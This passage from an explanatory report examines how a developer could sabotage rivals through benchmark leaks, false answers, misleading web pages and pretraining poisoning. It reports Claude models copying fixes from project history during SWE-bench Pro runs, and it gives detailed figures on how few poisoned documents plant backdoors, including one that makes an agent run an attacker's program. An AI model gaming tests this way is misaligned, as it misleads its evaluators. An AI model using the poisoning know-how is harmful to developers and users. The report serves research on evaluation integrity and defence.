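All of these experiments planted correct answers along with the questions, so they didn't measure the effect of questions alone. That effect is probably small, since the model would have no answers to memorise. If a benchmark's answers are public, a saboteur can copy them. Otherwise it has to solve the problems itself, and for tests with written answers it may need full solutions.

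The saboteur would also need a lot of copies. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's run, at seven times the compute-optimal length, 144 scattered copies added 19 points. A run at 107 times that length would probably need far more for the same gain, although a larger model may need fewer copies than a small one. Using Graf and colleagues' estimate that a planted comment has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set, even 144 surviving copies would take about 110,000 comments:

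144 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 110,000

That is for a single question, if each comment contains only one, so a 500-question benchmark would require about 55 million comments. The saboteur could use its own websites instead, but would have to vary the pages to avoid deduplication. Yang et al. and Spiesberger et al. showed that large models can learn from varied wording, but only when it made up a substantial part of a small, late training stage. It might have much less effect when scattered through trillions of tokens.

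The saboteur has little control over when a model sees the leaked questions during training, but can spread copies over many sites and hope that they end up throughout the run. A leak is most effective in the high-quality text used near the end of pretraining and in the post-training data, where a few copies could be enough, but developers choose this material more carefully.

A successful leak might not change the ranking. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) cites earlier research that reported inflation of a few points to twenty. It also notes that if every model has memorised a benchmark to a similar degree, all the scores rise together and the order stays the same. A saboteur that plants test items in a shared crawl but keeps them out of its own training data could even fall behind its rivals, at least until somebody exposes the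 leak.

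## How an inflated score can hurt the model's developer

A leak that raises a rival's score helps the rival at first. AI companies promote new models with coding scores, and customers use them to choose tools, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. The leak hurts the rival only if somebody exposes it, if developers and evaluators stop using a benchmark the rival did well on, or if the rival's own engineers trust the score and make bad decisions.

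The history of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how an inflated score can hurt a model's developer, although the benchmark's leaks were accidental as far as anyone knows.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 with the researchers behind the original SWE-bench. For each task, the model receives a bug report or feature request, along with the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve it. Hidden tests then check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. Many of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task, and kept 500. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, its model GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these.

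Signs of a leak appeared early because the reports and fixes were already public, but developers kept reporting their scores. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which 32.67% of successful solutions involved an answer already in the report or its comments. It also cites a 2025 study in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for files from outside the benchmark.

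By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were to blame, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and another 5.1% had other faults. OpenAI picked these tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the rest of the benchmark may have fewer flaws.

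A leak helps a model more when a flawed test requires a specific name, because a model that has read the original fix may remember that name. OpenAI first became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

OpenAI then looked for memorised answers in three models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, original fix and tests, and had it question each of the three models for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach to their answers. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not given away the solution, and staff read the examples that OpenAI published.

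All three models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 produced the exact code change from a task number and a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the problem and the fix from a task number alone. OpenAI published one example per model and no count of affected tasks, so its results don't show which developer benefited most.

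When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from the company Scale AI. OpenAI had run the same kind of search on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended the replacement for less than five months. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In a second audit, described in the same report, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined each one several times with access to the project's code, and a researcher, who had the final say, judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Five engineers per task reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI settled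 on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

This audit looked at badly made tasks, not leaks. Some descriptions were misleading or incomplete, some tests were too strict, and others were weak enough for an unfinished solution to pass. However, a model that scores 80.3% fails only 19.7% of the tasks, which is less than either estimate of the broken share, so the best models must have passed some broken tasks. Weak tests explain some of these passes. In the other cases, the models may have guessed what the tests required, remembered it from training or looked it up.

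Some models were certainly looking up the answer. The benchmark gave each one a copy of the project with its full history, which included the fix. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### When a team believes its own score

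A developer's engineers also use benchmarks to choose between versions of a model, and leaked answers can mislead them, but only if the leak raises one version's score more than the other's. Suppose they are comparing two collections of training text. A model trained on the first can really solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks, and a model trained on the second can solve 63%. If the first collection also contains enough leaked answers to add 5 points, the engineers see 65% against 63% and choose the worse text. If both collections contained the same leak, the scores would be 65% and 68%, and the engineers would choose correctly.

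An inflated score could also hide a weakness, since a team that sees a good score has less reason to work on the skill being tested. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can affect research priorities and the evidence behind safety decisions. It uses benchmark results under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding what precautions a model needs. Because an inflated score would make a model look more capable than it is, the more likely safety mistake is an unnecessary precaution or delay, which would still cost the developer money.

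OpenAI gives no example of either benchmark leading it to a bad decision. It also has internal tests, which a leak on the public web would not normally affect. A large developer that sees a high public score and a mediocre private score has good reason to distrust the public one. Smaller developers that depend on public benchmarks are probably easier to mislead.

### Shared exposure

A saboteur wants to hurt a particular rival, but accidental leaks have mostly affected everyone. Wu, He and colleagues (*BenchChecker*, 2026) estimated how much contamination had raised SWE-bench Verified scores. They counted a task as contaminated if the model had been trained on the task's project and the project's code still contained the fix shortly before the model's training data ended. To test whether the model had been trained on a project, they gave it the start of a repeated piece of code and checked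 whether it could supply a rare word that came next. In tests on three open models with known training data, the method distinguished contaminated tasks from clean ones fairly well.

Every closed model examined appeared to have been trained on the benchmark's projects. For the ten best entries on the leaderboard in October 2025, removing the contaminated tasks left 174 of the 500 tasks for eight entries and 149 for the other two. The entries lost between 5.2% and 11.8% of their original scores, with the top entry falling from 78.8% to 74.7%. Their order stayed the same apart from a few ties. This is a limited test of whether a leak can hurt one developer, because seven of the ten entries used Anthropic's models.

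*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* covers more developers, though only older models. It ranks 47 public models on four benchmarks with the original questions, and again with reworded ones. A model that had memorised the originals should do worse on the new wording. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. Only 3 of the 188 model-benchmark pairs showed clear signs that the model had gained more from the original wording than the others had.

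The same comparison does reveal a model with a large advantage that the others lack. When the researchers added small models deliberately trained on the answers to GSM8K, one of them fell 17 places once the questions were reworded. In a simulation, the overall ranking changed noticeably only when the leak gave some models an advantage of about 16 percentage points on the affected questions. A saboteur would find it hard to create that advantage through the web because it would require so many copies of each question.

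However, a correlation across 47 models is weak evidence about which model ranks first, because the margin at the top can be tiny. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its general index and GPT-6 Astra at 57. A leak that added two points to only one of these scores could determine which company can claim to have the best model.

Leaks can also affect models much more unevenly than these rankings suggest, particularly when models can find answers during the test. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) describes a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro that closes four ways of scoring without solving the task. One of the highest-ranked models scored 21.48 percentage points lower on it. A drop that large could badly hurt the model's developer if competitors' scores fell much less.

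### When one developer takes the blame

Even if the leaked questions reach every developer's model, the public may hear about only one. A developer can question a competitor's model through the same service that customers use, and OpenAI has automated this kind of questioning and published the answers on its own website. OpenAI included its own model, which made the evidence more convincing and meant that it shared the embarrassment. A saboteur could leave out its own model, and it would know which questions to ask because it had planted them.

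Accusations about benchmarks sometimes target several developers at once. Computing describes claims against six developers, and Yoan Sallami, who runs a software firm, said that the developers must have known.

Anthropic came closer to being the only developer blamed. In May 2026 a startup called Datacurve released a coding benchmark, DeepSWE, along with an audit of SWE-bench Pro. It ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and had an AI judge review the results. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had copied the fix from the project's history in more than 12% of the reviewed runs. Copied fixes accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's successes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Google's models copied the fix in around 1% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

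These figures come from about 90 runs per model, so 12% is only about 11 runs, and Datacurve had its own benchmark to promote. But a second company found the same behaviour in a later model. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, reports that 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the fix, and that its scores dropped sharply without the project history and with restricted internet access. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and has its own coding models, so this was also a company publishing evidence about a competitor.

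VentureBeat's article includes no reply from Anthropic and says some people might call the behaviour resourceful. Anthropic had already responded to a different suspicion, that its models memorised solutions. When it presented Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it removed every SWE-bench problem that an AI auditor flagged as probably memorised by any of the compared models. The new model's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. This was a reasonable answer to the suspicion of memorisation, but it didn't address copying during the test.

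The rankings changed when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index. OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Anthropic's agent with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, so the switch removed its worst result. Anthropic still came first because its newer Claude Fable 5 scored 77. In October, Anthropic also led Artificial Analysis's general index, 60% of which by then relied on private questions or answers. Neither index measures sales, and new models were arriving so quickly that it would be hard to tell whether Anthropic had lost any customers because of the accusation.

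Criticising a benchmark can also hurt the critic. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol. Sina's *双标?!* ("Double standards?!", 2026), an AI-edited post, describes complaints that OpenAI had turned against the benchmark just after Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's company, overtook GPT-5.5 on it. The timing proves nothing about OpenAI's motives, and others had already found serious problems with the benchmark. But a saboteur could expect similar suspicion if it exposed a leak on a test where a rival had just beaten it.

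The saboteur would also have to act quickly. SWE-bench Verified was in use for 18 months before OpenAI abandoned it, long enough for a developer to advertise an inflated score and then replace the model. Datacurve's audit in May covered Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but by mid-June Anthropic's entries near the top of the coding index were Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

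## Lowering a rival's score directly

A saboteur could try to lower the rival's score directly instead of leaking correct answers and waiting for somebody to discover them. It could publish false answers to test questions for the rival to train on, put up misleading pages for the rival's agent to read during a test, or mark useful pages so that the rival's filters discard them. The evidence is strongest for misleading pages, which researchers have tested in simulated web searches.

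### False answers in training text

In all the leak experiments described earlier, researchers planted correct answers. No published experiment appears to have tested how planting false answers to benchmark questions in pretraining text affects a model's score, so the closest evidence comes from research on training text that contradicts itself.

Models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one, according to *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026). This can happen simply because the correct answer is the most common. Suppose half the pages with the ferry question give the correct answer, 828, and the other half are split equally among five wrong answers. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives 828 a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 10%. Honest mistakes tend to differ from each other, which protects the correct answer, but a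 saboteur could repeat the same wrong answer every time.

To remove the effect of counting, the paper compares the correct answer with all the false ones together:

share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + the sum of P(false) over all the false answers)

In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, this share ranged from 7 points below to 5 points above the level expected of a model with no preference, depending on how the false answers in the training text were chosen. It fell below that level when the models could learn the rule used to choose them. Even then, the correct answer was more likely than the false one chosen by that rule.

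Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that when sources conflict, models learn faster from formal text with few spelling errors, and that this preference is clearer in larger models. A saboteur could easily write more carefully than a pupil on a homework forum. But the study also found that models favour text whose features suggest agreement with the majority of the data, and most copies of a popular benchmark are probably correct.

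A capable model can also calculate the answer to the ferry question, 18 × (6 × 7 + 4) = 828, so a memorised wrong answer would have to override that calculation. False answers are more likely to work on obscure facts, which a model can't derive.

A saboteur that leaks false answers would have some advantages over one that leaks correct answers. It wouldn't need to solve the problems, and it could target benchmarks that publish their questions but keep the answers secret, where few correct copies would counteract the false ones. A model that scores 90% could also in theory lose 90 points from false answers, while it can gain at most 10 from correct ones. However, even correct answers had little effect in long training runs unless the training text repeated them many times, and false ones would probably need more copies.

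### Answers that agents find during a test

Agents with web access sometimes find the answers to their test questions online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three of Perplexity's search agents on GPQA; SimpleQA, which asks for short facts; and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert questions. Agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets, for about 3.4% of the HLE questions, 1% of the SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of the GPQA questions.

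When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Few questions were affected, so the block probably lowered a whole benchmark score by no more than about half a point. But the researchers searched only for certain words in web addresses, so they missed answers on other sites. They also found almost nothing for agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which rarely retrieved Hugging Face pages.

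In one HLE run, an agent worked out an answer, then found a different one in a copy of the benchmark and submitted that instead. The copied answer was correct, but an agent that trusts a copy over its own work could also be misled by one with false answers.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, searched the content of the pages as well as their addresses. They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open model from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. On an older set, MedMCQA, it could find answers online to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 97.5% of these right, compared with 87.3% of the whole set. The researchers estimated that leaks raised its scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on biology and chemistry questions from HLE. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for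 60 of 100 MedQA questions.

Developers have reported smaller effects in their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company blocked a list of websites during HLE and had another model review every transcript for signs of leaked answers. Staff checked the flagged transcripts and marked confirmed cases as wrong. An improved check later caught three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require web search, three newly flagged solutions lowered the best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

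Anthropic also ran BrowseComp with teams of agents. The improved check flagged 11 of Opus 4.6's answers, and when Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got 8 right. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports that only 5 of 11 flagged answers were still correct after the same kind of rerun. These corrections cover only the cases the first check missed, so the original leaks may have had a larger effect.

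### Misleading pages

A saboteur could put misleading answers where agents now find leaked ones. The most direct test is in *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which mentions that a model provider could use misleading pages to lower competitors' scores. The pages in the test were all true, but each answered a question that closely resembled a test question and had a different answer. In the paper's example, an agent has to name the official winner of the Best Picture award and finds a page that truthfully names the film announced first by mistake.

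The team used 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model tried every question three times with the ordinary search results and three times with the planted pages added. The table shows accuracy without and with those pages:

| Model | xbench | GAIA | BrowseComp+ | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi Deep Research | 69.3% → 52.0% | 66.0% → 57.3% | 27.0% → 19.3% | 28.7% → 26.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.0% → 52.7% | 59.0% → 53.3% | 31.7% → 22.0% | 30.7% → 24.3% |
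| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% → 71.0% | 62.3% → 57.0% | 43.0% → 52.3% | 46.7% → 44.7% |

Scores fell by 5.9 points on average, with drops of about 9 points for Tongyi and GPT-5 mini and almost none for Gemini. One reason may be that Gemini rarely opened the planted pages. In a sample of 100 xbench runs per model, the pages always appeared in the search results, but Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs and Gemini did so in 2. Gemini's score on BrowseComp+ rose, and in at least one case it had used the neighbouring answer as a clue.

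The researchers also told GPT-5 mini to check exactly what each piece of evidence supported. It then gave the planted answer in 14.3% of xbench runs instead of 20.7%, but its accuracy with the planted pages rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%.

Zhang and colleagues kept the pages offline because publishing them might have contaminated later tests. For benchmarks that need the live web, they mixed the pages with real Google results and ranked everything by similarity to the agent's query. The planted pages closely matched the test questions, so they probably ranked higher than they would have in a real search. The experiment measures what happens once an agent sees such a page, but a saboteur would first have to get the page into the search results.

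Outright false pages can do much more damage when the model knows nothing about the subject. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) built four small, invented webs with 15,476 articles in total and placed one false article at the top of an agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, although the agents could search without limit and the true articles were still available. GPT-5 averaged 6.6 searches and page visits per question, barely more than the 6.5 it averaged without the false article. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

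These drops are probably larger than a saboteur could cause on a real benchmark. The researchers removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching, and real benchmarks may contain many such questions. The models tested are also more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at comparing sources.

*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) found that a page's effect on a model depends heavily on the page's search rank. Luo and Chen tested product recommendations rather than benchmarks. They took real search results for 225 products, replaced a real brand with an invented one and measured how often models recommended the invented brand. With only the first-place page altered, models recommended it in 2% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. When the altered page ranked lower, the range was only 1% to 4%. With the top three pages altered, it was 13.3% to 73.8%. The effect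 was weaker when models already had good knowledge of the real brands, so a false answer to a familiar question would probably have less effect too.

Getting a page to the top of search results may not be very hard. In 52.4% of Luo and Chen's searches, the first result was on a site where any account holder could post, such as a forum. They also cite a Chinese television investigation from March 2026, in which operators posted fake reviews and got an invented brand into AI assistants' top recommendations within hours. Benchmark questions are often more obscure than shopping questions, so a planted page could face less competition. But an agent may break a hard question into many searches, which the saboteur would have to guess.

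Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) also tested planted pages on real search services, though again with products. For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, they put pages about invented cameras on their own website, some with hidden instructions to the model. Microsoft's Bing Copilot was 2.5 times as likely to recommend a camera whose page contained such instructions as a comparable camera without them. Text on one page could also discredit a competitor's product. But the researchers mostly told the services to search the test website, so the pages didn't have to compete for a high rank.

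### Marking useful pages for exclusion

A saboteur could also try to keep good text out of a rival's training data. Some developers may discard any document that contains a canary string, a code that marks benchmark files. The string has to be public for this filtering to work, so anyone can copy it. If somebody pasted it into a comment on a useful page, a filter that discards whole documents would remove the entire page. The saboteur could ignore the string and keep the page in its own data.

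The argument for this route is based on how the filters work rather than on an experiment. Han and colleagues observed the opposite problem, in which people removed the canary string from copies of HLE and GPQA before uploading them. Both problems arise because nothing ties the canary string to the test items it is supposed to mark.

A saboteur would struggle to remove enough pages this way to make a large model noticeably worse. Graf and colleagues' calculation for planted comments gives a rough idea if its last factor becomes 7.2%, the share of pages that passed the filters with their original comments:

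0.034 × 0.719 × 0.072 ≈ 0.0018

About one attempt in 570 would remove a page the rival would otherwise have kept. At that rate, removing 1% of a collection of 443 million documents would take about 2.5 billion comments. A saboteur could concentrate on a narrow subject that a benchmark covers heavily, such as the 12 software projects in SWE-bench Verified, but the rival would lose only the marked pages, and much of the same information would be available elsewhere.

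Pasting test questions into useful pages could also lower a rival's score if its developer removes whole documents that overlap with a benchmark, because the useful text would be removed too. If the filter missed the questions, though, the saboteur would have leaked them to the rival.

### Targeting, duration and detection

Like leaked correct answers, false answers in a shared crawl could reach every developer that uses it except the saboteur. Exclusion markers would harm only the developers that obey them, who are likely to be the more careful ones. Misleading pages offer the best chance of hurting a particular rival, because models differ so much in which pages they open and rely on. A saboteur can test such pages on a rival's public model, but they would not affect tests run without web access.

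A false answer learned in training could last as long as the model, unless later training erased it, as often happened with leaked correct answers. A page missing from the training data would also affect the finished model permanently, but the developer could restore the page for the next model. A misleading page that the model finds during a test stops working once the evaluator blocks it and reruns the test, as Anthropic did with leaked answers. By then, the lower score may already have appeared in coverage of the model's launch.

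Misleading pages also leave the most evidence. Angulo and colleagues point out that the transcript of a run can show which pages an agent retrieved and how it reached its answer. But the reviews described above looked for correct answers obtained in the wrong way. An evaluator has less reason to investigate a wrong answer, particularly if the page behind it is true and never mentions the benchmark. False answers in training text leave no such record. The developer might notice only that its model repeatedly gives the same strange answer, or that it fails a question but solves a reworded version. A developer could easily find misused canary strings by searching its discarded pages for the code and checking whether those pages contain test items.

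## Poisoning web text to make a model worse

A saboteur could also try to make the rival's model give customers worse answers, whether or not its test scores change. Researchers have shown that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor in a model with billions of parameters. But a model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input, and no published experiment appears to have measured how much text it would take to make a model worse at everything.

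### How few documents a backdoor needs

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a certain percentage of it. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text, so the attacker has to supply more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, describes its pretraining experiments as the largest of their kind at the time.

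The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, with runs ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the text and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models. The poison was meant to create a simple backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

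To check whether it had worked, they gave each model 300 pieces of ordinary text to continue, with and without the trigger. They then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities a language model gives each of the text's n tokens. If every token had a probability of 1%, the perplexity would be 100. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

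The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model 250 of them made up this share of the training text:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's compute-optimal training run, a share about 22 times as large, yet they worked about equally well on both models. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes.

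In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than the share. The model needed more poisoned documents when many were in the same training step, perhaps because it has to learn the behaviour over several steps. This clustering would rarely affect a saboteur, whose documents would probably be spread thinly through the data.

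Two differences may explain why these results seem to conflict with the leak experiments, in which extra clean text diluted the effect of planted test items. All 250 poisoned documents taught the same behaviour, while only a few copies taught the answer to each test question. A trigger can also be a string that hardly ever occurs in clean text, so further training does little to correct what the model has learned about it.

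Planting a backdoor therefore takes far fewer attempts than leaking a benchmark. If a planted comment has an estimated 0.13% chance of reaching the training set, getting 250 in would take about 190,000 attempts, compared with 55 million for the 500-question benchmark. Graf and colleagues allow for a lower chance and put the number at 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. However, their simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment.

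It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough to poison a commercial model. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and only the two smaller sizes trained beyond the compute-optimal length, stopping at twice that length. Some commercial runs go many times further. Souly and colleagues warn that more complex behaviour might require more poisoned documents, and they did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training.

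They did continue training the English-to-German model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. They compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them.

### What survives post-training

Customers normally use a model after post-training, which can erase some of what it learned in pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tested whether poisoning survives post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into chatbots using clean data. They used 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250-document experiment.

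The gibberish backdoor survived safety training, and its trigger produced gibberish in response to as many as 100% of prompts. A backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions, also survived. A third was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but safety training overwrote it. The trigger still changed that model's behaviour, often making its answers incoherent.

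Zhang and colleagues then repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. At 0.01% it worked about as well as at 0.1%, and at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens, it still clearly survived post-training. It had no clear effect at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. The threshold in the 250-document experiment was in the same range, between 100 documents (168,000 tokens) and 250 documents (420,000 tokens). A few hundred documents might therefore be enough to plant a gibberish backdoor that survives in a finished chatbot, but neither study tested that directly.

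A more dangerous backdoor seems to need much more text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used three stages of post-training, without poisoned data, to teach the models to carry out tasks by typing commands. They counted an attack as successful on a test prompt if the agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts.

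The researchers tried two kinds of trigger: a rare string that the attacker would have to put in front of the agent, and ordinary text that could already be on the intended victim's computer. This table shows the attack success rate after all three stages:

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

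The backdoor began to work after the first stage of post-training, because that stage taught the models the format agents use to give commands. The later stages barely weakened it. Larger models were more vulnerable, which is worrying because commercial models are far larger than those tested.

Those results took about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with the rare string as the trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in a matching run with the full amount. Yet 2,500 is ten times the number of documents that reliably produced gibberish. The near-constant number may therefore apply only to simple behaviour, although this was a single run and the researchers did not test small amounts of poison with the more effective trigger. Even a 1.4% success rate could do real harm if the agent had millions of users.

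Souly and colleagues tested poisoning during post-training by fine-tuning two chatbots (training them further on example answers) to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a hidden action, set off by a trigger, in a 4-billion-parameter agent. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, whatever their share of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near that threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples. Too much poison could also spoil the attack, because without enough clean examples the agent also took the hidden action on inputs that lacked the trigger.

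Clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found sets of poisoned examples that planted no backdoor alone but planted a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples made it clear which feature was the trigger for the bad behaviour, which the poisoned examples alone had left ambiguous. A developer that tests a suspicious batch of data on its own could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

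### Why a backdoor would not lower test scores

Since a backdoor affects only the test items that contain the trigger, there is a simple limit on how far it can lower a benchmark score:

largest possible drop = share of items with the trigger × attack success rate

If one item in 1,000 contained the trigger and the attack always worked, the score would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. A trigger that never occurs in ordinary text wouldn't lower the score.

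When the trigger was absent, Zhang and colleagues could not use perplexity to distinguish the output of models with the gibberish backdoor from that of clean models. In the agent experiments, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on five common benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the poisoned models also did about as well as the clean model at ordinary command-line tasks.

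A saboteur would therefore have to get the trigger into the model's input. It could reveal the trigger after the rival's launch and let people watch the model break down. This would embarrass the rival but also help it find the poisoned text. The saboteur could also put the trigger on web pages, where it might disrupt a rival's agents as they browse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that website owners might use a gibberish backdoor in this way to stop models from using their pages. Either way, other developers' models trained on the same text could have the same backdoor.

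### Damage without a trigger

Poison can also work without a trigger, for example by making false claims about one subject, so that anyone who asks the model about it may get a bad answer. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as which of two rivers is longer. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did. The researchers also used 0.1% poison here, and they measured which answer the model assigned a higher probability, rather than what it wrote.

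Graf and colleagues used smaller amounts. They planted text favouring one of two competing companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the pretraining data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They then put the models through clean post-training. The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models preferred the favoured company than clean models did, averaged over three pairs:

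| Model size (parameters) | Before post-training, 0.001% poison | Before, 0.1% poison | After post-training, 0.001% poison | After, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% of that was about 520,000 tokens, not much more than the 250 documents contained. A bias on one narrow subject may therefore need little more text than a backdoor, at least before post-training. But post-training removed most of the bias, particularly in the larger models.

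The figures in the table come from poison laid out as a conversation with a chatbot, which a developer could easily filter out. When the researchers used ordinary prose instead, the largest model showed no bias after post-training, even with 0.1% poison. This is less alarming than the 2024 result, in which a bias survived post-training in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different data and post-training, and it isn't clear which of these caused the different results.

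False medical claims could do more serious harm. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues planted medical misinformation in training data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, poisoning 0.001% of the data increased harmful answers by 4.8% in response to prompts designed to draw them out. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. NYU Langone, the researchers' medical centre, reports that the most popular open benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models.

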